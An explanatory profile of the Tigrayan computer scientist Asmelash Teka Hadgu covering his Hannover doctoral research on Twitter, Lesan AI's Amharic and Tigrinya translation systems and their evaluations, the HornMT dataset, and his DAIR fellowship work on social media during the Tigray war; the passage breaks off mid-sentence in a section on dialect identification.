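# Asmelash Teka Hadgu: education, research, Lesan AI and the DAIR fellowship

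## Education in Ethiopia and doctoral research in Hannover

Asmelash Teka Hadgu is a computer scientist from Tigray, the northernmost region of Ethiopia. He is the co-founder and chief technology officer of Lesan AI, which builds translation software for Ethiopian languages. He is also a part-time fellow at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. He did his doctorate at Leibniz University Hannover in Germany, where most of his papers were about Twitter rather than translation.

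His later work centres on Amharic and Tigrinya, two Semitic languages related to Arabic and Hebrew. People speak Amharic across Ethiopia, and Tigrinya in Tigray and neighbouring Eritrea. Both languages use the Ge'ez script, or Ethiopic, in which a character usually stands for a consonant and its vowel. Tigre, a smaller language of the region, uses the same script.

Researchers call languages like these low-resource, meaning that they have little digital text or speech from which to train AI systems, however many people speak them. According to MIT Solve's *Lesan*, a profile of the company on a site for social ventures, the Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya editions of Wikipedia together come to less than 1% of the English edition, for languages with over 70 million speakers. The shortage matters for machine translation because current systems learn from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences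 paired with their translations. A system needs millions of these pairs, as Anteneh (2020) explained in *Machine Translation Startup Lesan Is Making Web Content Available in Ethiopian Languages*. Translation models are therefore more accurate for "high-resource" languages such as English and Mandarin, a gap that People of Color in Tech's *This AI Startup Is Better At Translating Ethiopian Languages Than Google* (2023) gave as background to Hadgu's work.

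### Free software in Tigray, and the question of degrees

Hadgu worked on software in Amharic and Tigrinya as an undergraduate. *Reclaiming Open Science in the Age of AI*, Hadgu's slides for a United Nations conference, describes a student project in Tigray to localise the Ubuntu operating system, OpenOffice and the Firefox web browser into both languages. Localising a program means translating its menus, buttons and messages and adapting it to local conventions.

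Hadgu credited free and open source software with making the project possible. Anyone may read and change the source code of such programs and distribute the result, so the students did not have to persuade a company to produce a Tigrinya edition. He gave the project's goal but not its outcome, so it is unclear how much of each program the students translated or whether anyone distributed the translations.

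He also gave no date and no university. The only source for the universities is an unsigned profile, me.sh's *Asmelash Hadgu*, which also gives no dates and is best treated as a lead. It lists a bachelor's degree in information technology, with honours, from Mekelle Institute of Technology. Mekelle is the capital of Tigray, so this at least fits the story of the student project. According to the profile, he then studied semantic web technologies (ways of making web data readable by machines) at the Politehnica university in Bucharest, and data mining and the modelling of complex systems at Université Lumière Lyon 2, with internships at IBM and Yahoo.

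Hadgu's links to universities in Bucharest and Lyon suggest a master's degree. Both universities belonged to the six-member consortium behind AIMAS's *DMKM Master Programme*, a joint master's in data mining and knowledge management that ran as an Erasmus Mundus project from 2010 to 2016. But me.sh lists no master's degree, and Hadgu's name does not appear on AIMAS's page. The first paper on *Asmelash Teka Hadgu*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, is a 2012 comparison of proximity measures with Djamel Abdelkader Zighed and Rafik Abdesselam. A 2013 paper with Costin-Gabriel Chiru deals with dividing a text by sentiment. These papers are consistent with study elsewhere in Europe before Hannover, but they are not evidence of a degree.

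### The doctoral plan

DAIR's staff profile *Asmelash Teka Hadgu* and a United Nations biography both place Hadgu's doctorate at Leibniz University Hannover and describe its subject as applied machine learning for scholarly communication, crisis communication and natural language processing in low-resource settings. The two texts share most of their wording, so they probably count as one source. Neither gives a title or year for the thesis, and dblp has no entry for it. The university's own repository would be the place to look for the title and year.

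In 2013 Hadgu published with Venkata Rama Kiran Garimella and Ingmar Weber on political hashtags in the United States, and with colleagues including Patrick Siehndel on finding missing references in learning courses. In 2015 he and three co-authors published a method for linking Twitter topics to Wikipedia articles. By then he was at the L3S Research Center in Hannover, with Robert Jäschke as his doctoral supervisor, and had a plan for his thesis.

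In *Mining Scholarly Communication and Interaction on the Social Web*, Hadgu (2015) started from a gap in studies of how scientists use social media. Some researchers had studied a few scientists closely by hand, while others had analysed huge numbers of posts without knowing much about who wrote them. He proposed research in four parts that would combine the two approaches.

The first part was to link profiles across platforms. Suppose U is the set of names under which someone publishes and c is a user name on another platform. The task is to learn a function f(U, c) that equals 1 if U and c belong to the same person and 0 otherwise. Names are the strongest clue, but he also wanted to use the topics people write about and the shape of their networks, hypothesizing that co-authors are more likely to follow and retweet each other.

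The second part was filtering, or deciding which posts are scientific. Selecting posts by hashtag or journal link alone gives a biased sample, so he planned to combine several signals. The third part was to measure the attention that research receives outside journal citations, weighting links so that one from a computer scientist would count for more than the same link from a conference's automated account. Finally, the system would recommend people and papers based on what researchers share rather than what is popular with the general public.

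Hadgu described the proposal as being at an early stage. The papers that followed went furthest on the first part.

### Finding computer scientists on Twitter

In their 2014 paper *Identifying and Analyzing Researchers on Twitter*, Hadgu and Jäschke developed a method for identifying computer scientists on Twitter, who were not listed in any directory.

Hadgu and Jäschke began with conferences because they assumed that computer scientists follow the Twitter accounts of conferences in their field. Using a Wikipedia list of 268 conferences, they guessed account names from each conference's acronym and year, and separately searched conference web pages for links to Twitter. After filtering the results and having experts check them, they had 170 seed accounts belonging to 98 conferences. An account became a candidate if it followed a seed, was followed by one, or retweeted one, which gave 52,678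 candidates. They also tried expanding a second time, but dropped the idea after getting more than 30 million accounts.

To train a classifier, they needed accounts known to belong to researchers. They took the 1,304,283 author names in dblp, discarded any that occurred more than once, and looked for exact matches among the names on candidates' profiles, finding 9,191. As counterexamples they used 1,500 random Twitter users, the seed accounts and 24 large companies, 1,694 in all.

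They then described each account by features that a person might check, such as whether the biography contains a word like "phd" or "professor", whether the web address has a tilde (common in university home pages), and how many tweets carry a scientific hashtag. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was the best of four types of classifier, with an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines precision (the share of accounts labelled as researchers that really are) with recall (the share of real researchers who get the label), and 1 is perfect. Hadgu and Jäschke then ran the random forest on the remaining candidates, and it labelled 38,368 as researchers and 5,015 as not.

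The 0.94 is less impressive than it looks. A much simpler classifier that only counted words scored 0.93, and the counterexamples were mostly random Twitter users, who are easy to tell apart from people who follow computer science conferences. The training data contained few of the hard cases, people who follow the conferences but aren't researchers. Such people must have been common among the candidates, since only 7% of those who came in through SIGGRAPH, the big computer graphics conference, had a match in dblp.

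The positive examples contained errors too. Three experts checked 150 of the name matches and judged 109 (73%) correct and 21 wrong, but could not decide on 20. Most of the doubtful accounts did at least belong to computer scientists. Hadgu and Jäschke acknowledged that their definition of a scientist was pragmatic. It included Bill Gates, who had one publication in dblp and ranked second among the matched researchers whom other researchers retweeted most.

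The matched accounts had about the same spread of first-publication years as dblp as a whole, so Twitter use did not seem to lean towards younger computer scientists. Hadgu and his co-authors kept using the framework. In *Social Activity versus Academic Activity* (2015), Pujari, Hadgu and colleagues compared researchers' Twitter networks with their academic ones. In a 2017 article, Hadgu, Stephanie Linek and others looked at whom professors and doctoral students follow.

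### Learn2Link

The weak point of the 2014 method was that it matched people by name alone. *Learn2Link* (Hadgu and Gundam, 2020) addresses this problem. It takes up the function from the doctoral plan that determines whether a given Twitter account belongs to a given dblp author.

They first rebuilt the data, which now had 187,732 candidates, 53,830 of them classified as researchers. They identified known matches mainly through links, such as a Google Scholar address on both profiles or a home page that points to a Twitter account. After manual checks, they had 5,375 pairs.

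Their system makes four comparisons, each with its own neural network:

- **Names.** The network reads names character by character. Hadgu and Gundam trained it on 40,289 pairs of variants of one author's name and 40,891 pairs of different authors, choosing authors who share a first or last name so that one common word would not be enough.
- **Pictures.** An existing face recognition model turns each photograph into a list of 128 numbers, and the network compares the lists.
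- **Contacts.** A method called node2vec does something similar for a person's position in a network, using mutual follows on Twitter and co-authorship in dblp.
- **Content.** The network checks whether someone's tweets refer to the titles of the author's papers.

A final network combines the four results.

| Evidence | F1 on true matches | F1, weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names | 0.80 | 0.94 |
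| Pictures | not reported | 0.90 |
| Contacts | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Content | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| All four | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The 97% in the abstract is an average over matches and non-matches, weighted by their numbers, and the non-matches were both more numerous and easier to classify. On true matches, the combined system had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.86, so it missed about one in seven real matches. Its overall score of 0.90 is still a substantial gain over the 0.80 achieved with names alone.

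Hadgu and Gundam used known matches to fill in missing connections in both networks, which enlarged the co-author network by almost 30%. They do not say whether they excluded the test pairs from this step. If they didn't, the networks contained information about some of the correct answers, which may have inflated the result.

### Following a crisis as it happens

The second strand of the doctorate came out of a research project on communication during crises. Hadgu worked on the project with Claudia Niederée of L3S and Sallam Abualhaija, later of the University of Luxembourg. The three built a tool for aid organisations and presented it in *Sover! Social Media Observer* (2018). Hadgu and Niederée had already written a paper in 2016, with Kaweh Djafari Naini, on how people on social media reacted to refugees.

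It addresses the problem that the vocabulary of an event changes by the minute. An aid worker who starts collecting tweets with two or three keywords will soon miss most of what people are posting. The aid worker can keep adding the most frequent hashtags in the results, but this brings in irrelevant tweets when people attach a popular hashtag to unrelated material, a habit Hadgu had studied in 2013 with Garimella and Weber, or when another big event happens at the same time.

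Hadgu, Abualhaija and Niederée (2019), in *Real-time Adaptive Crawler for Tracking Unfolding Events on Twitter*, solved this with a second stream of tweets. The first stream, F, contains tweets that match the current keywords. The second is Twitter's public random sample of about 1% of all tweets, from which the program removes those that match the keywords, leaving S°, a picture of everything else people are discussing. For each candidate keyword k, a hashtag or a pair of adjacent words, the program estimates

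P(k|F) = |F_k| / Σ_i |F_i|  and  P(k|S°) = |S°_k| / Σ_i |S°_i|

where |F_k| is the number of tweets in F that contain k, and the sums run over all the candidates. A word that is common in F and rare in S° probably belongs to the event. A word common in both is probably noise. The program combines these estimates with what it believed about the keyword before, using Bayes' theorem, and adds the keyword to the search if the ratio of the two likelihoods passes a threshold. It drops keywords that no longer qualify, and the user can overrule it at any point.

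Hadgu and colleagues tested Sover! by replaying tweets from the first two hours of the attack on a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016, updating the keywords every five minutes. Sover! averaged an F1 score of 0.81, against 0.62 for an earlier method that follows popular hashtags. The test covered only one event and one competing method, and the replay contained no retweets, so it is limited evidence of how well the tool works in general. The German Red Cross also tried Sover! in a large exercise modelled on the 2013 European floods. The tool picked up the German hashtags for "flood" and "storm" without anyone entering them, and Hadgu and colleagues found it particularly useful for finding pictures that showed the scale of the disaster.

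### Matching questions across languages

Of the three fields in Hadgu's biographies, low-resource language processing is the least documented in this period. The closest work before 2020 is *Cross-lingual Short-text Matching with Deep Learning* (Hadgu, 2018), which describes a system he entered in a competition sponsored by the Chinese company Alibaba. Contestants had to decide whether two customer questions in Spanish meant the same thing.

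The difficulty was that the organisers supplied only 1,400 labelled pairs of questions in Spanish, compared with 20,000 in English. They also supplied 55,669 unlabelled Spanish questions with English translations, but allowed no other training data. Training on the small Spanish set and Spanish translations of the English pairs did not work well.

Hadgu used English as a bridge. He reduced each English sentence to its essential words, ignoring their order, and looked for sentences that came out identical. If the English versions of two Spanish questions matched, he treated the Spanish questions as a matching pair. If an English version matched a question in the labelled data, he replaced that question with the natural Spanish one and kept the label. This produced 76,178 Spanish training pairs. He tested the first procedure on the labelled English data, where it found only 8.3% of the true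 matches, but about 98% of the pairs it identified were correct. Missing most of the matches was acceptable because so much unlabelled text was available.

The entry came 7th of 1,027 teams in a ranking based partly on originality and business use. The new data seems to have mattered more than the network's design. Hadgu reported a big jump on the leaderboard after adding the pairs, but the best of his own networks only tied with an existing one on his validation set.

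English and Spanish are both rich in data, and no Ethiopian language appears in the paper. But translating Tigrinya poses the same problem more severely, because there are too few paired sentences and no easy way to get more, and Hadgu had now had some success at making pairs from unlabelled text. His first paper in dblp on an Ethiopian language, an evaluation of Amharic machine translation, followed in 2020. His co-authors were Adam Beaudoin, with whom he had founded Lesan, and Abel Aregawi.

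## Founding Lesan and building its translation system

Hadgu and Adam Beaudoin founded Lesan in 2019, according to a company profile by Entrepreneur First, a programme that helps people find a partner and start a business. Beaudoin told Anteneh that the two met at the programme's Berlin branch. Beaudoin, who had run international development programmes in two countries, became chief executive, and Hadgu became chief technology officer.

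Loline Mag's *The Rise of Ethiopian AI Startups* names only Hadgu as founder, and the MIT Solve profile cited earlier calls him "the founder and CTO" without mentioning Beaudoin. But an older MIT Solve entry, *Lesan AI*, lists Beaudoin as co-founder and chief executive, and Hadgu's DAIR biography calls Hadgu a co-founder. The evidence for two founders is much better. Beaudoin may have left before the company wrote the later profile, but that is a guess.

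Abel Aregawi, the third member of the early team, was the project manager and ran operations in Ethiopia. He comes from Addis Ababa, has degrees in computer engineering and business, and had expanded recycling programmes across the country for another start-up.

Lesan is based in Berlin, the address given in *Error Analysis of Tigrinya*, a conference poster from the company by Haile, Ali and Teka. MultiLingual's *Machine translation for low-resource languages* describes the team as based in Ethiopia. Both are partly right, since Anteneh reported in September 2020 that Lesan had staff in Germany and Ethiopia. By then the company had also gone through Facebook's connectivity accelerator in London and the High-Tech Seed Lab in Berlin, and had raised a first investment round of undisclosed size.

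The founders wanted to let people read the web in their own language, and to fund this by selling translation to companies that wanted customers in Ethiopia. Their first product was an Amharic API, which let other companies' software send in text and get a translation back. A Tigrinya version was in beta testing. Lesan also offered a document translation service for clients who needed flawless text.

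### From a printed page to a translation

The founders' main problem was the shortage of parallel text. *Lesan – Machine Translation for Low Resource Languages* (Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin, 2021), a short paper for the demonstration track of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes how they dealt with it. They crawled news, religious and legal websites, and also went to media companies, libraries and archives for translated books and magazines, many of which existed only on paper or in awkward file formats.

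A scanned Tigrinya page from an archived magazine published in both Tigrinya and English is only an image, so software has to recognise the characters. Tigrinya has many more characters than English. Gaim and Park (2025), in *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya*, count 32 consonants with seven vowel forms each and five further sets with five forms each, for a total of 249. The vowel forms are modifications of one basic shape, so misreading a small stroke can change the vowel and therefore the word. Lesan built its own recognition system for the Ge'ez script and added a post-editing step to correct wrong characters and words.

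The next programs remove duplicates, check the language and split the text into sentences. The language check matters because Amharic uses the same script, and software easily confuses the two.

Now the system has to find out which English sentence translates which Tigrinya one. It can't just match the first with the first and the second with the second, because translators merge, split and drop sentences. Lesan's system proposes candidate pairs and scores each with two existing translation models, one for each direction. For a Tigrinya sentence x and an English sentence y, the first model gives the cross-entropy

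H(y|x) = −(1/|y|) Σ_t log P(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1}, x)

where |y| is the number of words in y and y_t is the word at position t. This is the model's average surprise at each English word, given the Tigrinya sentence and the English words so far. The second model gives H(x|y) in the same way. The system then uses a weighted average of the two to decide whether the pair is a translation. Two directions are safer than one. If the English leaves out half of the Tigrinya sentence, every English word may still look plausible, but the reverse model will find the missing half surprising.

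This step needs translation models before the corpus for training them is complete. Hadgu and his co-authors did not explain where the first models came from, but they may have trained rough ones on the pairs they already had.

The sentence pairs from the magazine then go into training a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern translation systems. A Transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers and keeps revising the list in light of the other words. From each list it computes a query, a key and a value, stacks these into matrices Q, K and V, and combines them:

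Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key. Multiplying one word's query by another word's key measures how relevant the second word is to the first. The softmax turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1, and the first word's new representation is the weighted average of the values. The encoder, one half of the network, processes the whole Tigrinya sentence this way. The decoder, the other half, produces the English word by word, using the encoder's output and the words it has already produced. Training adjusts the network to give the human translation a higher probability.

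Context is especially important in Tigrinya because the script does not mark doubled consonants. Gaim and Park give the example of *qäräbä* ("he approached") and *qärräbä* ("he offered"), which are written identically in the script. The network can distinguish them only from the surrounding words.

The last step, back-translation, uses Tigrinya text that has no English version. Lesan's Tigrinya-to-English model translates it into rough English, and each rough sentence and its Tigrinya original become a training example for the English-to-Tigrinya model. The machine's mistakes are only in the input, so the model learns to imitate Tigrinya written by people. *An Exploration of Data Augmentation Techniques for Improving English to Tigrinya Translation* (Kidane, Kumar and Tsvetkov, 2021) studied several variants of the method for this language pair. Hadgu had used a related idea in 2018, when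 he made Spanish training pairs from unlabelled customer questions.

According to DW's *Bridging the AI language gap in Africa and beyond* (2023), Lesan also pays contributors, mainly students, to find trustworthy books and newspapers, digitise and translate them, and match each sentence with its translation. Hadgu told DW that small, carefully chosen datasets are enough to build useful models.

It is unclear how small the corpus is, because the NeurIPS paper gives no figure. The company told MIT Solve that it had found a way to build datasets with millions of translations. That would be far more data than most academic studies of Tigrinya have used, which Gaim and Park found was fewer than 20,000 sentence pairs. Hadgu and his co-authors also did not test the system with individual steps left out, so their results don't show how much the scanned books and back-translation each contributed.

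### Testing Google and Yandex on Amharic

Lesan's founders needed to measure their progress but were wary of the usual method. A system trained and tested on religious texts can score well and still be useless for news, and the score means even less if some test sentences also occur in the training data. In *Evaluating Amharic Machine Translation*, Hadgu, Beaudoin and Aregawi (2020) therefore built a test set from news headlines, Wikipedia, tweets and everyday conversation. They collected the tweets with a search tool that Hadgu had written with Jäschke. The Amharic sentences mostly cover local matters, and the English ones mostly cover world events.

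They advertised for translators in a Telegram group. Of the 198 people who replied, 124 received a trial of ten sentences and 28 went on to translate fifty lines. The finished set has 997 sentences translated from Amharic and 1,915 from English.

Hadgu and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which compares a machine's output with a human translation:

BLEU = BP × exp(¼ Σ_{n=1..4} log p_n)

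For each n from 1 to 4, p_n is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the human version. BP is a penalty for output that is too short. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, so a perfect match scores 100. The test took place in February and March 2020.

| Direction | System | News | Wikipedia | Twitter | Conversation | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
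| Amharic to English | Google | 30.8 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 30.5 | 23.2 |
| Amharic to English | Yandex | 1.2 | 1.5 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| English to Amharic | Google | 13.7 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| English to Amharic | Yandex | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Yandex was close to useless. It did better on Twitter, but probably only because links and user names stay the same in translation and count as matches. Hadgu and his colleagues had noticed a version of this problem. The standard software splits a web address into many small pieces, each an easy match, so they turned the splitting off.

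They concluded that both systems were worse at translating into Amharic than out of it. BLEU is a poor way to compare the two directions because Amharic uses one word where English uses several, so one wrong ending makes the whole word count as wrong. The two directions were also tested on different sentences. The paper has no score for Lesan's own system.

### Lesan against its competitors

The NeurIPS paper reported that comparison, this time with human judges. Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin asked experts to pick 20 news stories of one or two paragraphs on varied subjects, so that the developers would not choose the texts. The experts then scored the systems' translations in shuffled order, without knowing which system had produced each one. A 0 meant completely wrong, 1 a major problem, 2 a minor problem that changing a word or two would fix, 3 a good translation with flaws of style, and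 4 accurate and fluent. The paper does not give the number of experts or sentences.

Each cell below has the average score for single sentences, followed by the average for whole stories.

| Direction | Lesan | Microsoft | Google | Yandex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amharic to English | 2.68 / 2.71 | 2.13 / 2.06 | 2.58 / 2.54 | 0.23 / 0.19 |
| English to Amharic | 3.25 / 3.17 | 2.57 / 2.54 | 2.98 / 2.88 | 0.28 / 0.20 |
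| Amharic to Tigrinya | 1.94 / 1.86 | 1.92 / 1.85 | not tested | not tested |
| Tigrinya to Amharic | 1.94 / 1.77 | 1.60 / 1.44 | not tested | not tested |
| English to Tigrinya | 2.33 / 2.19 | 2.32 / 2.17 | not tested | not tested |
| Tigrinya to English | 2.78 / 2.63 | 2.01 / 1.89 | not tested | not tested |

Lesan has the highest score in every row, but two of its six wins are effectively ties, since it beat Microsoft by only 0.01 or 0.02 in translation into Tigrinya from either language. Scores typically differed from their average by about 0.5. If that is the variation among the 20 stories, each average is uncertain by roughly 0.1, so the lead over Google from Amharic to English is not secure either. The lead over Google into Amharic is more secure, and the lead over Microsoft from Tigrinya to English is large.

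According to the paper's abstract, Lesan outperforms systems "such as Google Translate and Microsoft Translator across all six pairs". The results support this claim for Google in only two directions. Microsoft was the only competitor in the four Tigrinya directions, probably because Google did not yet offer the language.

The judges also rated Google's translations into Amharic (2.98) higher than its translations into English (2.58), whereas translation into Amharic had scored lower on BLEU in 2020. The texts were different and Google may have improved in between, but the ratings are a reason to distrust the earlier result.

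Hadgu and his co-authors were testing their own product. They took sensible precautions by shuffling the outputs and letting the experts choose the stories, and they published the evaluation data so that others could check it. Still, the company selected the judges, and a test on 20 news stories is little evidence of how well the system translates medical leaflets or conversation.

Google offered Tigrinya by 2023, when Abdelkadir, Abadi and Hadgu tested its system alongside Microsoft's and Lesan's in *Error Analysis of Tigrinya* (2023). The Berlin poster by Haile and colleagues presents the same study, with the same three people listed under other parts of their names. They collected snippets from about 800 articles on politics, business, science and the arts, and two experts labelled the errors, agreeing on 72% of the labels. They found quality problems in 61.2% of cases, most often mistranslations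 and omissions, and the arts were the hardest subject. The poster pools the three systems' errors, so its results can't be used to rank them. DW reported in 2023 that Lesan outperformed Google in Amharic and Tigrinya, but cited no test.

More recent studies by other researchers have had different aims. In *Low-Resource English—Tigrinya MT*, Teklehaymanot, Gidey and Nejdl (2025), two of whom work at Hadgu's old research centre, L3S in Hannover, built a test set of 4,000 sentences from religious texts, news, health guides and schoolbooks. They compared off-the-shelf multilingual models with one they had trained further on Tigrinya, and found that the extra training helped substantially. In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) catalogued the errors that one publicly available system made on medical text in Amharic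 and Tigrinya. They then tried rephrasing the source sentence or translating through a related language, and found that neither method reduces the clinical risk when the underlying system is poor.

Gaim and Park write that the lack of shared tests covering several kinds of text makes Tigrinya systems in general hard to compare. Lesan's 2021 scores also predate NLLB (No Language Left Behind), the 200-language model Meta released in 2022. Lesan led in some translation directions in 2021, but it is not known whether it still does.

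### HornMT

To address the lack of shared tests, Hadgu and Aregawi worked with Gebrekirstos Gebremeskel to release *HornMT* (2022) in March 2022, an open dataset for testing translation of languages of the Horn of Africa. It consists of short news items in English, Amharic, Tigrinya, Oromo, Somali and Afar. Oromo, Somali and Afar are Cushitic languages and appear in the dataset in Latin letters. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) lists 57 million speakers for Amharic, 37 million for Oromo, 25 million for Somali, 9 million for Tigrinya and 2 million for Afar.

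Every item exists in all six languages, so a researcher can test translation from Afar to Somali directly, without going through English, or compare one system's results on the same sentence in five languages. Labels mark each item as local or global news and assign it to one of 12 topics, such as sport or conflicts. Twelve people worked on the five African languages, with money from the Lacuna Fund, which the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre set up.

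The release notes don't state the number of items. *Toucan* (2024), a paper on translation for African languages, lists 21,848 examples in HornMT across 15 language pairs. Six languages make 15 pairs, so this comes to about 1,460 items, or more if the researchers left some out. That is far too few to train a translation system but reasonable for testing one. *EthioLLM* (2024), a project on language models for Ethiopia, included HornMT in a larger translation benchmark.

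A test set loses its value if developers train on it. Hadgu, Beaudoin and Aregawi warned of this leakage problem in 2020, and Hadgu has since accused Meta of training on HornMT.

### Users, customers and speech

All the figures for Lesan's use come from the company. The older MIT Solve entry lists over 100,000 users and 9 million translations. The NeurIPS paper of December 2021 reports more than 10 million translations, and the later MIT Solve profile lists 12 million, but only 90,000 users. A running total of users cannot fall, so the company must have changed how it counted or rounded up generously the first time. It also did not define a translation, which could be anything from one word to a long article.

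According to the later profile, many people used Lesan to translate news, health information and teaching material from English. Others translated local reports about the war in Tigray into English to reach more readers.

Lesan's free web translator brought in users, and its paid work came from translating documents. The older MIT Solve entry lists the consultancies Dalberg and McKinsey as clients and gives a staff of three full-time employees and eight contract translators. Lesan's *Accurate and fast translation for Ethiopian languages*, an undated services page that survives as a copy on another website, adds the clients Renew and i4Policy and advertises more than 100 translators. It offers document translation in Amharic, Tigrinya, Oromo, Somali and English. The API it advertises costs €20 per million characters and handles only Amharic, Tigrinya and English. In 2020 Lesan had planned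 to launch Oromo within months, but the page offers it only through the document service.

The company has since moved into speech. DW mentioned speech technology for Amharic and Tigrinya in 2023, and Hadgu's United Nations biography credits him with "state-of-the-art" speech recognition for languages of the Horn of Africa, but gives no error rates or comparisons. Lesan also has more competition in Ethiopia than it did in 2019. Loline Mag lists Addis AI, which makes an Amharic voice assistant, and Hasab AI, which was preparing a transcription service for African languages. The magazine suspects that most Ethiopian AI start-ups adapt foreign models, and names Lesan as an exception because it built its own translation model.

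## The DAIR fellowship, collaborators and present roles

Timnit Gebru grew up in Ethiopia and co-led Google's Ethical AI research team until December 2020, when she announced that the company had fired her. According to Rebernik's profile *Timnit Gebru* (2023), she attributed this to her support for a paper she had co-written on dangers of AI such as bias, environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, attributes it to her complaints about workplace discrimination. In 2021 she founded DAIR to do AI research outside the large companies, with communities those companies neglect. By October 2023 its team of 15 included computer scientists, refugee advocates and labour organisers.

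Hadgu joined DAIR between 2021 and March 2023, most likely around August 2022. DAIR's profile of him gives no start date. On 10 August 2022, Amha reported in *Machine Translation Startup Lesan Partners with Timinit's DAIR* that the two organisations would study and develop open-source language tools together, and DAIR describes his job as developing this partnership. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating the AI Hype*, the notice for a seminar he gave on 10 March 2023, lists him as a fellow.

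### Social media and the Tigray war

The partnership aimed to build open-source tools for analysing social media in Tigrinya, Tigre and Amharic. It was a response to the war of 2020 to 2022 between Tigray's forces and the Ethiopian federal government, which Eritrea supported. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, estimates that more than 600,000 civilians were killed, a figure towards the upper end of a wide range of estimates. It says Gebru's model for DAIR came from the harm that poorly supervised American platforms did to her communities during the war. Citing Amnesty International, it adds that Facebook and TikTok were not designed to monitor violent posts in languages like Tigrinya.

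DAIR researchers later studied the moderation problem. According to Tech Policy Press' *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*, they used keywords to collect 5.5 million Twitter posts about the war and wrote labelling rules based on the platform's own policies on hateful and violent speech. Participants labelled 55 random posts a week, a limit meant to spare them distress, then met to discuss the labels they disagreed on.

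Knowing the language was not enough to identify harmful posts. allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War* gives the example of the Tigrinya word *weyane*, "revolutionary". Eritreans use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party that governed Tigray, but Tigrayans do not. The Ethiopian government and its allies often used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the party. Software that only searched for the word would therefore find both harmless and threatening posts. Even people with the right linguistic and cultural knowledge missed harmful posts if they had not spent enough time on the platforms.

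The Internet Society Foundation's *The Effect of Social Media Platforms on Neglected Countries and Diaspora Communities* describes a grant of $502,941, ending in July 2024, to DAIR and the non-profit Code for Science & Society. The project was to examine how Eritreans at home and abroad use social media and what part the platforms played in the Tigray conflict. It included plans to work with linguists to build classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to detect hate speech in Tigrinya and other languages.

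There is no sign that DAIR and Lesan released the social media tools. DAIR's profile of Hadgu names none, and the foundation lists only three publications from its grant: a magazine article about Gebru, an article on researchers' access to social media, and a 2023 workshop paper. The workshop paper is probably the one Hadgu wrote with Gebru and Paul Azunre, since it comes from the same workshop. Twitter closed the free data service for academics that DAIR had used, which may have hindered the work, but that is a guess. Hadgu and his colleagues did release two Tigrinya datasets in this period, one on translation errors and one on dialects.

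Such tools are still needed. DAIR's *Social Media Platforms Are Spreading Violent Warmongering Content Encouraging All-Out War* warned of a new conflict between Ethiopia and Eritrea. In September 2026, Ethiopia Observer's *Fighting breaks out between the federal government and Tigray regional forces* reported that war had returned to Tigray.

### Where Tigrinya translation goes wrong

Hadgu wrote the error analysis of Google, Microsoft and Lesan with Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir and Negasi Haile Abadi. Abdelkadir, of the University of Minnesota, studies how people interact with AI and has been a research intern at DAIR. Abadi worked at Lesan, so two of the three authors were again testing their own company's product.

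Their 805 snippets, about half in each language, came from news sites, social media, textbooks and Wikipedia. There were about 100 snippets per subject and language, so a system could not do well by translating only news well. According to NegasiHaile's *Dataset for Tigrinya-English Machine Translation Evaluation*, the release notes on Abadi's GitHub account, two native Tigrinya speakers fluent in English rated each translation from 0 (broken) to 4 (excellent), first sentence by sentence and then as a whole snippet. A system that translates each sentence well but gets wrong who "she" refers to in the next one would do worse on the second rating.

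The raters also labelled the type of error using MQM-DQF, a standard scheme that separates accuracy errors, such as omissions, from problems of fluency, terminology or style. Haile and colleagues reported on their poster that mistranslation and omission together came to 66.2%. These errors are more dangerous because a reader who does not know the source language can spot clumsy grammar but not a missing sentence.

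Arts and culture was the hardest subject, which may be partly because its snippets were longer and left more room for mistakes. They averaged 49 words in English and 42 in Tigrinya, compared with 30 to 35 in the other subjects. Length does not explain why science and technology was the second hardest, since those snippets were no longer than the ones on politics.

The three systems together did worse from Tigrinya into English than from English into Tigrinya. In Lesan's 2021 test, Microsoft's system had also done worse into English, but Lesan's had done better. Either Lesan's advantage had shrunk or the other two systems pulled the combined result down. The released data could show which, because it contains each system's translation of every snippet with its ratings and error labels. The licence lets anyone reuse the data, so another researcher could work out the ranking that the paper omits.

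The release notes state that each rater did half of the work, yet the poster reports 72% agreement between them. Agreement can only be measured on snippets that both raters labelled, so there were presumably some, but neither document states how many.

Haile and colleagues recommended training on more subjects and more varied sources, partly to help systems handle different dialects. Hadgu's other 2023 workshop paper was about these dialects.

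### Telling Tigrinya dialects apart

A translation system trained mostly on one variety of Tigrinya may work poorly for speakers of another, and developers cannot check for this unless they know which variety a text is in. In *Tigrinya Dialect Identification* (2023), Haileslasie, Hadgu and Abate therefore trained software to distinguish three dialects, which they called Z, L and D.

They had to find the text first. Lesan AI's *Tigrinya Dialect Identification (TDI)* (2023), the published dataset, draws on these sources:

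| Dialect | Source | Sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z | *Kilte Zantatat*, a book | 1,041 |
| L | *Fato*, a book | 764 |
| L | *Erqi Enderta*, a book | 405 |
| D | Posts by two Facebook users | 754 |

The researchers could not find a book in D, so they turned to two people who consistently write in it on Facebook. Native speakers then translated sentences from one dialect into another, which enlarged the dataset. The translations also matter for the experiment, because if each dialect appeared only in its own book, software could tell the books apart by their characters and places without learning anything about dialect.

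The best of the methods they tried, a character-level convolutional neural network, was right 92.98% of the time. A network of this type turns each character into a list of numbers and slides small filters along the text. At position i, a filter that covers k characters computes

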